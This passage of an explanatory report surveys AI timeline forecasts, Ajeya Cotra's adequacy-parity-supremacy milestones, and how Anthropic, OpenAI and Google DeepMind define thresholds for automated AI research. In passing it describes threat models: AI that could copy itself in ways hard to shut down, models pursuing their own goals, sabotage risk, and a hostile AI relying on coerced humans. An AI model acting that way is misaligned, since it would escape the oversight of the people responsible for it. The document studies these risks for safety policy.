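Newman had also cited Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected, even when one allows for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo agreed that the forecast resembled project planning and might share its usual optimism. Lifland gave the rule little weight. Three years earlier, Lifland's median date for AGI had been around 2060, and it had since moved to about 2031, so adding more delay would have made the earlier forecasts worse. Newman accepted this as evidence against the rule.

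### The year in the title

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team chose the scenario's dates. By publication it had moved to 2028, and Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. According to a front-page footnote quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the scenario showed "something like our mode", meaning the most likely single year.

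A forecast with a long tail of later dates can have a mode well before its median. Suppose a forecaster gives these chances of a stage arriving in each year.

| Year | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 15% | 38% |
| 2029 | 10% | 48% |
| 2030 | 7% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | 100% |

The most likely year for the stage to arrive is 2027, the median is 2030, and the chance that it arrives after 2027 or never is 77%. Lifland's actual view was similar. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* quotes him as giving a 20% chance that events would move at least as fast as in the scenario.

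Many readers seem to have taken the year in the title AI 2027 as the team's central prediction. When the AI Futures Project published a model with later dates in December 2025, one reader took this as a slip from 2027 to 2031 and wrote that it had cost the team some trust. Kokotajlo replied that the medians had been later than 2027 from the start. The reader was still partly right, because the medians had also moved. A month earlier, the team had added a note to the website to clarify the difference between the title year and its medians.

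The footnote was accurate, but far more people see a title than a footnote. This communication failure has a lasting effect, because an ordinary revision of a few years now looks like a failed prediction.

### What a detailed story can support

Psychologists have long known that added detail can make a story seem more likely, even though it can only lower the story's probability. If each step in a scenario has an 80% chance of following from the one before, five steps have a 33% chance of all happening, and ten have an 11% chance. Newman saw the same weakness in AI 2027's supplements, where one intuitive estimate builds on another, so confidence in the result should be well below confidence in any single step.

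A detailed scenario can be worth considering even if it is unlikely to happen exactly as written. Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote AI 2027 because there were no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through. The website compares the exercise to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which officers run without expecting the war to unfold exactly that way. The team also held a contest for rival scenarios, and titotal responded with "Slopworld" but did not present it as a forecast.

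A scenario can show whether a series of events fits together and which decisions people would face along the way. Nearly all of titotal's findings concern when a superhuman coder might arrive, so they don't undermine this use. But a scenario's coherence isn't evidence for its dates, which have to come from the timeline model or the forecasters' judgement.

Lifland and titotal also disagree about whether such a model should influence anyone's decisions. In titotal's view, people should not base life choices on a model that has no strong theoretical basis and has not been tested against data, and should instead look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replies with the example of someone considering law school, which is expensive and pays off over decades. Enrolling as usual assumes that AGI is far away, while deciding against it assumes that AGI may be near. Since either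 choice relies on a guess about timing, Lifland prefers to make the guess explicit and improve it with a model.

Other readers mostly welcomed titotal's critique but didn't accept all of it. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the AI blogger Zvi praised titotal's care and noted that Kokotajlo and Lifland had already revised their estimates. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models* also praises the technical work but describes titotal as much more confident about the philosophical conclusions than about the timelines.

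Lifland's argument justifies taking an early date seriously, since a 30% chance is enough for that, but it does not justify relying on the model to distinguish 2027 from 2030. The team points out that large corrections are normal in this field, and that updating the inputs of an earlier model by Tom Davidson moved its median from about 2040 to about 2030. That is a good reason not to single out AI 2027 for blame, but also a reason to distrust the exact year that any of these models produces.

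In June 2025 the AI 2027 supplement had no prominent warning about the forecast's reliance on intuitive judgment. Lifland hesitated to add one, partly because he feared outsiders would dismiss the work as useless. By December the AI Futures Project had added a disclaimer stating that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and involves high levels of uncertainty".

### The AI Futures Model of December 2025

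At the end of that month, the team replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, which combines the separate timeline and takeoff calculations into one simulation.

| Part of the forecast | April 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | Superhuman coder | Automated coder, which replaces a company's whole coding staff |
| Evidence it extrapolates | Time horizon, or RE-Bench followed by a list of gaps | Time horizon, with one optional gap |
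| AI's help with research | Interpolated between two estimated multipliers | Calculated from coding ability, research taste and computing power |
| After coding is automated | A separate calculation from human-only research years | The same equations continue |
| Start of the simulation | 2025 | 2012, so users can compare it with the past |

Progress in the new model depends on effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the quality of the training methods. If a company triples its computing power and finds methods that get twice as much from each chip, its effective compute grows sixfold. The time horizon rises with the logarithm of effective compute. A shortage of chips or money therefore slows the horizon's growth, and AI that helps find better methods speeds it up. In the model, coding is fully automated once the horizon, plus any optional gap, reaches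 the user's requirement.

From then on the simulation tracks research taste, the AI's skill at choosing experiments. Automated coding lets a company run experiments faster until it runs short of computing power. Meanwhile the AI's taste improves, and it becomes a SAR when its taste matches the best human researcher's. After that, better taste produces better AI, which has better taste still, but new ideas also become harder to find. If taste improves quickly enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. Some simulated futures reach superintelligence within months of a SAR, while in others the acceleration fades until the company gets more chips.

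According to the AI Futures Project, the new model structure put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Most of the change came from better modeling of how AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The interpolation bug had been in this part of the old model. New evidence about AI contributed less to the change.

The team still adjusts the model's output by judgement. With Lifland's inputs, the model's median for an automated coder was late 2030, which Lifland moved to mid-2032 to allow for unknown errors and possible shortages of data. Lifland also raised the chance of superintelligence within three years of an automated coder from 43% to 60%, because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy. Kokotajlo intuitively expected earlier dates than the model gave, but mostly deferred to it.

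The new model addresses most of titotal's specific complaints, but not the one about complexity. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the new model, while METR's alternative has eight. One of the 33 sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, which titotal had criticised in the original model. Changing that parameter alone can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

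## Ajeya Cotra's six milestones: what happens if the humans are removed

To predict when coding will be automated, a forecaster using the AI Futures Model must first guess what time horizon would let AI replace a company's coders. A removal test avoids that guess by considering how much a field of work would still produce if all its people left. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, uses this test to define three stages: adequacy, parity and supremacy. Each can apply to AI research or to AI production, which makes six milestones.

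### The three stages

Cotra argues that removing the people from any major sector today would cut its output by 100%. Farms have far more machinery than they did in the year 1000, but if nobody could do any farm work, the combine harvesters would stand idle and everyone would starve.

AI reaches adequacy in a sector when removing the people would first reduce output by less than 100%, even if the AIs could barely keep going by themselves. It reaches parity when removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people would. People would probably still be better at many important tasks at that point, so losing them would still reduce output greatly. Supremacy begins when removing the people would raise output. Chess has already reached this stage if the goal is to win as many games as possible per dollar, because a human partner only adds to the cost.

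The words "per dollar" matter because supremacy makes sense only when money or time is limited. If people cost nothing and took up no time, the AIs could ignore them, and removing them would gain nothing.

The stages have to come in this order. Removing the AIs can't reduce output by more than 100%, so if removing the people would reduce it by less than removing the AIs would, AI has already reached adequacy.

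Cotra chose AI research and AI production because they are likely to set the pace for every other sector. AI production covers chips, the factories and equipment that make them, power plants, and everything else needed to build and run AI systems.

### One research team at five points

The table shows an invented research team as its AI improves. Without AI, the team's people would always produce 100 units of progress a month.

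| Point | People and AI together | AI alone | Loss if the people leave | Loss without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 150 | 0 | 100% | 33% |
| Adequacy | 200 | 2 | 99% | 50% |
| Parity | 400 | 104 | 74% | 75% |
| Cotra's earlier "full automation" | 1,000 | 760 | 24% | 90% |
| Supremacy | 3,000 | 3,030 | Gain of 1% | 97% |

At adequacy, the AI alone would need more than eight years to produce what the whole team produces in a month. At parity, the team would still lose almost three quarters of its output if the people left.

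The two losses at adequacy add up to 149%. People and AI make each other more productive, so part of the output disappears whichever side leaves, and both losses include that part. If *H* is what the people produce alone, *A* what the AI produces alone and *J* what they produce together, the two losses add up to

2 − (H + A) / J

which equals 100% only if *J* is exactly *H* + *A*, meaning that neither side helps or hinders the other. For farming, Cotra guesses that giving up the machines would cut yields by well over 90%. Removing the farmers would cut them by 100%, so the sum is above 190%. In the supremacy row the sum is only about 96%, because the people slightly hold the AI back.

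Both losses are fractions of the same *J*, so parity is the point at which AI alone would produce more than people alone. The progress multiplier doesn't determine when that happens. If AI has doubled a team's pace, the team would lose half its output without the AI, whether the AI alone could produce 2 units a month or 150.

### Dependence that task scores miss

Heron, the invented system with the 92% benchmark score, might not reach adequacy, because people still did 40 hours of each 100-hour project. If even one of those hours went to essential work that Heron couldn't do, the team would never finish a project without those people.

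The share of work automated can mislead in the same way, because an economy could be 99% automated and still produce nothing if the people left. In a debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee expects specialised machines to take over 95% to 99% of many physical jobs, but a person would still carry parts to the machine or repair it when it broke.

Human help can also matter a great deal even when it takes very little time. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes spending an hour or two writing guidance for AI agents, which then did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on each of two large software projects. The agents occasionally needed to be reminded of their priorities or told to keep going. Greenblatt expects that 15 minutes of human tips every day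 or so would have improved the results considerably. Measured by hours worked, the human share of such a project would be close to zero, but a removal test would count everything the project lost without the tips.

### Nobody runs the experiment

Cotra expects it to be hard to tell when AIs first reach adequacy, because no AI company would remove its researchers to test what AIs can do alone, or hand research over to AIs that could barely do it.

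In April 2026 Cotra thought AI research had not reached adequacy. She expected that agents working without humans would probably get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she wasn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code for several years might still advance the field a little. The length of the test matters, because two weeks of progress before agents stall is significant when measured against a month but almost nothing when measured against a decade.

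Whether agents get stuck depends partly on whether they can divide up large projects. In March, Cotra suggested that agents that can consistently finish 80-hour tasks might keep a project of any size going, with some acting as managers and the rest completing the pieces. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who never see the whole might itself be a two-month task.

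It also depends on whether agents recover from their mistakes, and Greenblatt's trials give mixed evidence. On the two software projects, bad decisions did little lasting damage because the agents could keep testing and correcting their work. On an AI research task, they made only as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They were poor at finding ideas and at deciding which ones to pursue. A person had also chosen the task for them, whereas a research programme has to keep finding new ones.

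Cotra's forecasts show that it is much easier to check whether AI can do a task than whether it can manage without humans. In January, Cotra was about 80% confident that AI would solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. That question was settled in July, when several systems got full marks, according to *hurtling through 2026*. Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, but no scheduled event can settle that forecast. Measures of how much direction each task needs, such as Anthropic's automation levels, are easier to collect because they don't require removing humans from the work.

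For the parity comparison, the effect of removing the AI is easier to estimate than the effect of removing the humans. If AI multiplies the pace of progress by *m*, removing it reduces that pace by a fraction 1 − 1/*m*. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded in November that AI was probably roughly doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Removing the AI would then about halve the pace, and Anthropic would be at parity if its AI alone could sustain more than half the current pace, but evidence of acceleration doesn't establish whether it could.

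### The 25% definition

The January forecast, on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, used a different test. AI research would count as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. Cotra called the figure "pretty arbitrary". Cotra imagined that, in practice, researchers would set broad goals that would take several people years to achieve, and thousands of agents would run the experiments on their own.

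Cotra later described this stage as somewhat better than parity. In the invented team the gap between the two is large, because the amount the AI produces alone has to rise from 104 units to 760. The definitions also don't guarantee that parity comes first. Suppose the people alone produce 80 units, the AI alone 76 and the two together 100. Removing the people lowers output by 24%, which satisfies the 25% definition, but removing the AI lowers it by only 20%, so the team has not reached parity. That case is unlikely, since AI good enough to produce 76 units alone would probably add more than 20 to the team's output.

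Because the 25% definition measures progress on benchmarks, it would stop working once those benchmarks were saturated.

Greenblatt's post is also the most detailed response to the April proposal. It adopts parity but specifies more precisely which humans and which AI are removed. AI research reaches parity when the leading company would be better off firing everyone who can program or has done machine learning research than going back to the AI of 2020. Specifying a year helps because "no AI" is an odd condition for people whose job is to study AI. The superhuman AI researcher is a related but stricter milestone, since Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, compare the AIs with a team of the best human researchers in the world.

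Greenblatt also uses the term "full automation", but for a stage at which firing all the people would slow progress by only about 5%. If firing them slowed AI research by 15%, the research would be fully automated by Cotra's January definition but not by Greenblatt's.

### Cotra's dates, and how far a definition moves them

When Cotra published the six milestones on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecast that AI research would reach adequacy within a couple of years and parity a couple of years later. Parity would amount to having millions of researchers working on AI instead of thousands, which Cotra thought would speed up progress enough to bring supremacy within another year.

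Redwood Research gives Cotra's medians for two of the milestones alongside Greenblatt's own.

| Milestone | Cotra's median | Greenblatt's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI research parity | Early 2030 | Early 2031 |
| AI production parity | Mid-2032 | Late 2034 |

The definitions in the production row are not exactly equivalent, because Greenblatt's also requires AI to reach parity at everything that helps to win wars.

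Cotra warned that anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years can "easily double or triple" their median forecast by changing the definition. Cotra's own forecasts varied about this much, with research adequacy about two years from April 2026, research parity just under four and production parity just over six. In January, Cotra also gave different odds for different definitions being met by the end of 2026: 10% for near-full automation of AI research, 5% for AI that outperforms the top human expert in every field, and 2.5% for AI that could survive without people.

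Some changes of definition matter less. Greenblatt gave a 30% chance of research parity by the end of 2028 and 26% for the stricter version of full automation. The two figures are close, presumably because Greenblatt expects AI that reaches parity early to improve quickly afterward. Definitions matter most to people who expect slow progress between stages.

The gap between the median dates for two stages can be longer than the likely wait between them. Suppose the first stage has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten, and the second stage has the same odds once the first is over. The median date for finishing the first stage is one year from now. Both stages take one year only 36% of the time, so the median date for finishing the second is 11 years from now. The median dates are ten years apart, but the median wait, which is also the most likely one, is one year.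 Greenblatt's median dates for research parity and for AI that dominates top experts are about 3.5 years apart, but if parity comes before 2035, Greenblatt's median wait is only about 1.75 years.

All these dates are from before METR's investigation of Anthropic. In November, Cotra wrote that the findings, taken at face value, implied much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

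### Removing people from production

Cotra expects AI production to follow research fairly quickly. AI systems that emerged from research supremacy would need far less data than today's systems to learn new skills, including how to operate robots, run mines and make chips. After that, the main job would be to build enough machines for them to control.

Cotra and Lee debated when AI will become self-sufficient, meaning that it could keep maintaining itself and increasing its own numbers if every human died. This standard is close to production adequacy but stricter, because barely producing something is not enough. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not meet it within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance in the first 20.

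Lee doubts that robots will soon match the human hand or run for years without expensive repairs. Six years ago Lee wrote about a sidewalk delivery robot that worked well and seemed about to become common, but it still hasn't. Knowledge is another obstacle, because much of what chip workers know is not written down. If everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

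Cotra replies that robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, and that chip-making skills are valuable enough for companies to train AI on them. A more capable AI could also work out unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. Cotra's argument is stronger for chip factories, where demand already exceeds supply, than for the thousands of minor suppliers behind them. For those suppliers, Cotra relies on general-purpose robots, which Lee thinks will take longest.

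Cotra also suggests tracking how many people the AI industry still needs, which researchers could do without removing anyone. Cotra guesses that it needs tens of millions today. Cotra and Lee disagree about how far that number could fall before robots can do everything. Cotra thinks a few thousand people, directed by AI through earpieces, might eventually be enough. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because someone has to be present at every mine and telephone pole that needs a human.

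A count like this would give a warning well before adequacy. Cotra points out that once the AI industry needed only a few thousand people, a hostile AI could rely on a small group of coerced or willing humans. A safety rule triggered by production supremacy would take effect far too late, since Cotra expects every country to depend on a fully automated military by then.

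## Company safety frameworks: from task tests to the pace of research

A safety rule has to take effect long before AI can run a whole sector alone, so the AI companies that write such rules set lower thresholds. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in September 2023 and revised eight times since. The policy lists capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and the precautions each one requires. Anthropic added automated AI research to the list in October 2024 and has since changed its test for that capability four times.

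| Date | What counts as reaching the threshold | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Doing software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, as a sign that AI could survive and copy itself unaided | Task score |
| October 2024 | Doing an entry-level remote researcher's job, or dramatically speeding up AI scaling | Replacement or speed |
| March 2025 | The same two tests as separate thresholds, with the higher one at about 1,000 times more effective compute in a year | Replacement, then speed |
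| February 2026 | Fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Speed |
| April 2026 | Doubling the pace expected without AI's help, or replacing all the company's researchers | Speed or replacement |
| July 2026 | Doubling both that pace and the fastest pace seen before AI helped much, or replacing all the researchers | Speed or replacement |

The July wording, in version 3.4, is still in force according to the policy page that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December.

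### Tasks of two to eight hours

Anthropic's 2023 threshold covered AI that could earn money, pay for its own computing power and run copies of itself that would be hard to shut down. The company tested for early signs of these abilities with software tasks of two to eight hours. A model that reached the threshold would automatically have needed stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that AI at this level did not need those safeguards, and it kept the tasks as a checkpoint that would lead only to more testing and preparation.

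Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), failing the checkpoint still ruled out the harder thresholds, because a model that could not do a wide range of such tasks could not have automated AI research either. Passing it did not show that a model had reached those thresholds, since a model can complete an eight-hour programming task without being able to do a researcher's job.

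Ruling out a capability also requires getting the best performance from the model. Anthropic (2026) admits in its record of policy changes that some of its first-year tests did not use basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of having seriously underestimated its models to be low.

### The thousandfold year

A model could reach the first threshold for AI research, set in October 2024, either by doing the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely or by dramatically speeding up the growth of effective compute. These are very different events. A company might automate its junior jobs without making much faster progress, because its experiments would still have to wait for chips.

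In March 2025 Anthropic split these into two thresholds. The lower one, replacing the entry-level researcher, called for security against thieves not working for a government and a written case for how the company had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The higher one, dramatic acceleration, required at least enough security to stop a government from stealing the model.

Anthropic gave the higher threshold a number. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power used to train leading models had grown 4.2-fold a year. Better algorithms added the equivalent of another 2.8-fold, and improvements made after the main training run another threefold. These factors multiply:

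4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Two years of growth at that rate multiply effective compute by 35 twice, so fitting them into one year would require

35² = 1,225

which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. The rounding hardly matters, since a thousandfold increase is still 1.94 years of growth at the old rate.

The inputs matter more, because the threefold figure for improvements after training was an informal estimate and squaring the total magnifies any error in it. The threshold would be about 550 if the true figure were two and about 3,500 if it were five. A company comparing its progress with a fixed 1,000 could therefore be early or late without knowing it.

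If training compute kept growing 4.2-fold a year, better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 238, compared with 8.4 in an ordinary year. That is about 2.6 years' worth of improvement in methods in one year, so to double the overall pace, AI would have to speed up research on methods by considerably more than a factor of two.

Taken literally, the figure could also be reached without any help from AI. If methods kept improving at their usual rate, a 120-fold increase in training compute would have been enough. Anthropic clearly did not intend this, because the threshold was for AI with "the ability to cause" the acceleration. But the figure measured only the acceleration, and the 2025 policy did not explain how to establish what caused it.

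### A survey of sixteen employees

By February 2026, task-based tests could no longer rule out even the lower threshold. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, above the two-to-eight-hour range. Anthropic's Risk Report from that month describes two internal test suites. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the first, which asked models to improve machine learning code. It scored 0.613 on the second, which used scaled-down versions of the company's own research projects. Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher if the score had been below 0.6, a cutoff the suite's designer had chosen by judgement.

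Anthropic then relied mainly on its staff's judgement. It asked 16 technical employees whether Opus 4.6 had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software and tools. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. Employees said that the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

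A survey like this has the advantage over a task suite of covering the job itself, and people who use a model every day notice failures that no benchmark records. The employees found, for instance, that Opus 4.6 had trouble revising its plans when given new information. But the result depends on who answers and how they understand the question. When Anthropic announced on 10 February that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, it acknowledged that reaching this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

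Anthropic had partly prepared for this difficulty. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. A company that adopts a precaution early has less need to know exactly when the precaution is required. This approach works for a written report, which costs little, but it would be harder to justify for security strong enough to keep out a foreign government.

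### METR's review of the survey

In May 2026 METR published an outside assessment of this evidence, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but did not think the Risk Report had shown this.

The most damaging problem was the set of answers employees could choose from. The lowest probability on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered both 1% and 40%, though these call for very different responses when a threshold is meant to warn of a catastrophe. Sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported a unanimous result.

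Five of the 16 initially gave an answer other than "unlikely", and Anthropic messaged them to ask what they had meant. It concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and found no sign of strong pressure, but it pointed out that following up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk could bias the total. One of the five never directly answered the question, so Anthropic should have counted 15 answers of "unlikely" and one missing, rather than 16. METR expected the company to correct this.

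The survey's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. It included a statement that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether stricter safeguards applied, and its key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these faults and the small sample minor.

METR's own experiments gave it another reason to doubt the survey. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. If people misjudge how AI affected work they have just finished, they are unlikely to predict accurately what a new model could do after three months of improvements. This makes the survey's productivity figures less reliable, as well as its conclusion about replacement.

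The review also criticised the threshold itself. If AI did all the programming, ran every experiment and analysed the results, people might only choose the direction of the research. The research would not be fully automated, because people would still be needed, but it might progress several times faster. Anthropic could therefore correctly conclude that AI couldn't replace its researchers and still miss the acceleration it most wanted to detect.

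METR agreed about the risk because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. The second kind of evidence is only available after a release, so a company can't use it to decide whether to release a model. For future surveys, METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording, and either a lowest answer of under 1% or letting people enter any percentage. It also suggested tracking the efficiency of algorithms and spending on research, which might reveal an acceleration sooner.

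METR did the review under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything, and the published criticism is severe enough to suggest that the agreement did not soften it much.

### From replacing a junior to doubling the pace

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a rewrite of the whole policy, took effect on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the company announced its verdict on Opus 4.6. The new version removed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. A model would now reach the threshold for automated research when it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This definition restated the higher threshold from 2025 but left out its number.

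The concern about models with goals of their own moved to a separate category, for AI that a company relies on heavily and that has access to sensitive systems. Whether a model falls into this category depends on how people use it as well as on what it can do, so a company could move an existing model into the category by giving it more access. In its February report, Anthropic accepts that some of its models already met the criteria.

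The consequences of crossing a threshold also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the industry, and the company says it cannot promise to follow the stricter recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

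In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people, but noted that the company had always been able to revise them. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic did say that it might lower its requirements if a competitor crossed a threshold without similar safeguards.

Under the current policy, Anthropic plans to respond to automated research with ambitious security projects, comprehensive records of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. If it removes important information from the public version of a Risk Report on a model that can automate research, it must give the full report to an outside reviewer. It promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor.

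Readers soon noticed that the February wording was ambiguous. Fitting two years of progress into one could mean that AI capabilities as a whole advance twice as fast, or that researchers become twice as productive. On the second reading, the threshold had arguably been reached before the policy took effect, because the median estimate among employees surveyed about Opus 4.6 was that the model had doubled their productivity.

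In April Anthropic chose the first reading. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* compared the pace of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" with the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI. The company explained in a footnote that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its output. This is the same gap between labour uplift and progress multiplier as in the Heron example.

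The footnote gives a simpler example than the 35-squared calculation. If training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would mean 81-fold growth in a year. If compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years. AI 2027 forecasts that a superhuman coder would speed up software progress fivefold, so AI would reach Anthropic's threshold before that stage.

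Version 3.1 also requires that much of the doubling plausibly comes from automated research and not from hiring, more chips or a general rise in productivity. It brought back a replacement test at a much higher level. The threshold is also met if models could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

That standard is stricter than Cotra's parity, at which a company would still lose a lot of output if its people left. A company whose AI could replace its whole research staff would very probably have doubled its pace of progress already, so the speed test should normally be met first. The replacement test is a useful backup if people can't agree on how fast progress is.

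### The July change of baseline

The April wording sets the threshold at double the pace of progress expected without AI, so a company can cross it without speeding up if that expected pace falls. Suppose a company progressed at 10 units a year before AI helped much. A chip shortage would now have cut this to 5, but AI's help keeps it at 10. The company has crossed the threshold because 10 is twice 5.

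Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) decides that this case does not count. The pace must now be double the expected pace without AI and also double the fastest pace that Anthropic observed, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. If *E* is the first of these and *F* the second, the observed or expected pace *P* must satisfy

P ≥ 2 × max(E, F)

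In the example, *E* is 5 and *F* is 10, so the company needs 20 units a year.

Anthropic chose this baseline because it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. If AI's help only offsets a slowdown, the existing trend may just continue. The argument is sound for that purpose, but the new baseline gives less warning. If the chip shortage in the example ended and AI still doubled the pace the company could manage without it, progress would jump from 10 units a year to 20. The company would then cross the threshold with no change in its models.

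Both baselines are hard to measure. *F* is at least in the past, but *E* is the pace of a hypothetical company with the same chips and staff and no significant help from AI. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The policy also lets Anthropic act on a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company did so in November 2026, when it told investors that, based on expected future models, it had met the threshold.

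### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other leading companies have also moved from task tests to the speed of research and the replacement of human researchers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement alongside biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to severe risks. Google DeepMind's thresholds below are from the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025.

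| Company and level | Threshold | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Speed (labour uplift) |
| OpenAI, Critical, first test | A superhuman research scientist agent | Replacement |
| OpenAI, Critical, second test | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Speed |
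| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates | Speed |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost | Replacement |
| Anthropic, first test | Can replace all its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Replacement |
| Anthropic, second test | Doubles the pace of progress | Speed |

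The companies define all of these thresholds in terms other than task scores. They still run benchmarks, but as evidence about whether a model has reached a threshold.

OpenAI's High level is the hardest to classify. It refers to a human job, the mid-career engineer, but treats the AI as an assistant added to each existing researcher, not as a replacement for anyone. The level therefore describes how much more work people can do. It doesn't specify the size of the increase, which depends on what limits each researcher's work. An extra engineer helps a researcher who is short of programming time far more than one who is waiting for chips.

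OpenAI's speed test for its Critical level requires progress five times as fast as in 2024, while Anthropic's threshold requires progress twice as fast as its own baseline. If AI made progress three times as fast at both companies, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold, but OpenAI would not have met its speed test. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether three times was "substantially" faster. Its first framework, in May 2024, gave a threefold gain in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example, but later versions left the figure out.

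OpenAI calls its speed test a lagging indicator. The framework gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time for a generation, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. If "several months" means 12 weeks, OpenAI would have produced three new generations, or more than a year of progress at the 2024 rate, before the test confirmed the speed-up. OpenAI says it will halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, so a late result could defeat the purpose of halting. The other Critical test, the superhuman research scientist, is meant to give earlier notice, but the framework doesn't specify how to recognise one.

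"Any team" in Google DeepMind's replacement test could mean at least one team or every team. On the first reading, automating the work of a small group that tunes existing models would be enough. On the second, AI would have to be able to do every team's work, which is close to Anthropic's test. The limits on cost also differ. AI that could do all the research at three times the cost of the staff would qualify under Anthropic's rule but probably not under Google DeepMind's.

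All three companies chose their own thresholds and decide for themselves whether they have crossed them. Outside reviews like METR's make those decisions easier to criticise, but a rival or regulator still can't compare the companies directly, because "Critical" at one doesn't correspond to any particular level at another.

### Why the law counts computing power

Legislators needed a threshold they could apply to every company alike, and they chose the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million.

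A company can calculate a model's training compute before the model is finished. If it trains on 20,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total is 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, training reaches the European threshold in about 14 days and the Californian one in about 145. The company doesn't have to choose tasks, find people to compare the model with or ask employees for their opinion. More training compute has also generally produced more capable models, so it is a reasonable guide to which models deserve attention.

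Both laws use compute mainly to decide whom to regulate. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, including the thresholds at which they think a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The voluntary code of practice that supports the European law similarly asks companies to define their own levels of risk. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for both laws. Companies therefore decide when AI research counts as automated, although under SB 53 a company that breaks its own framework can be fined.

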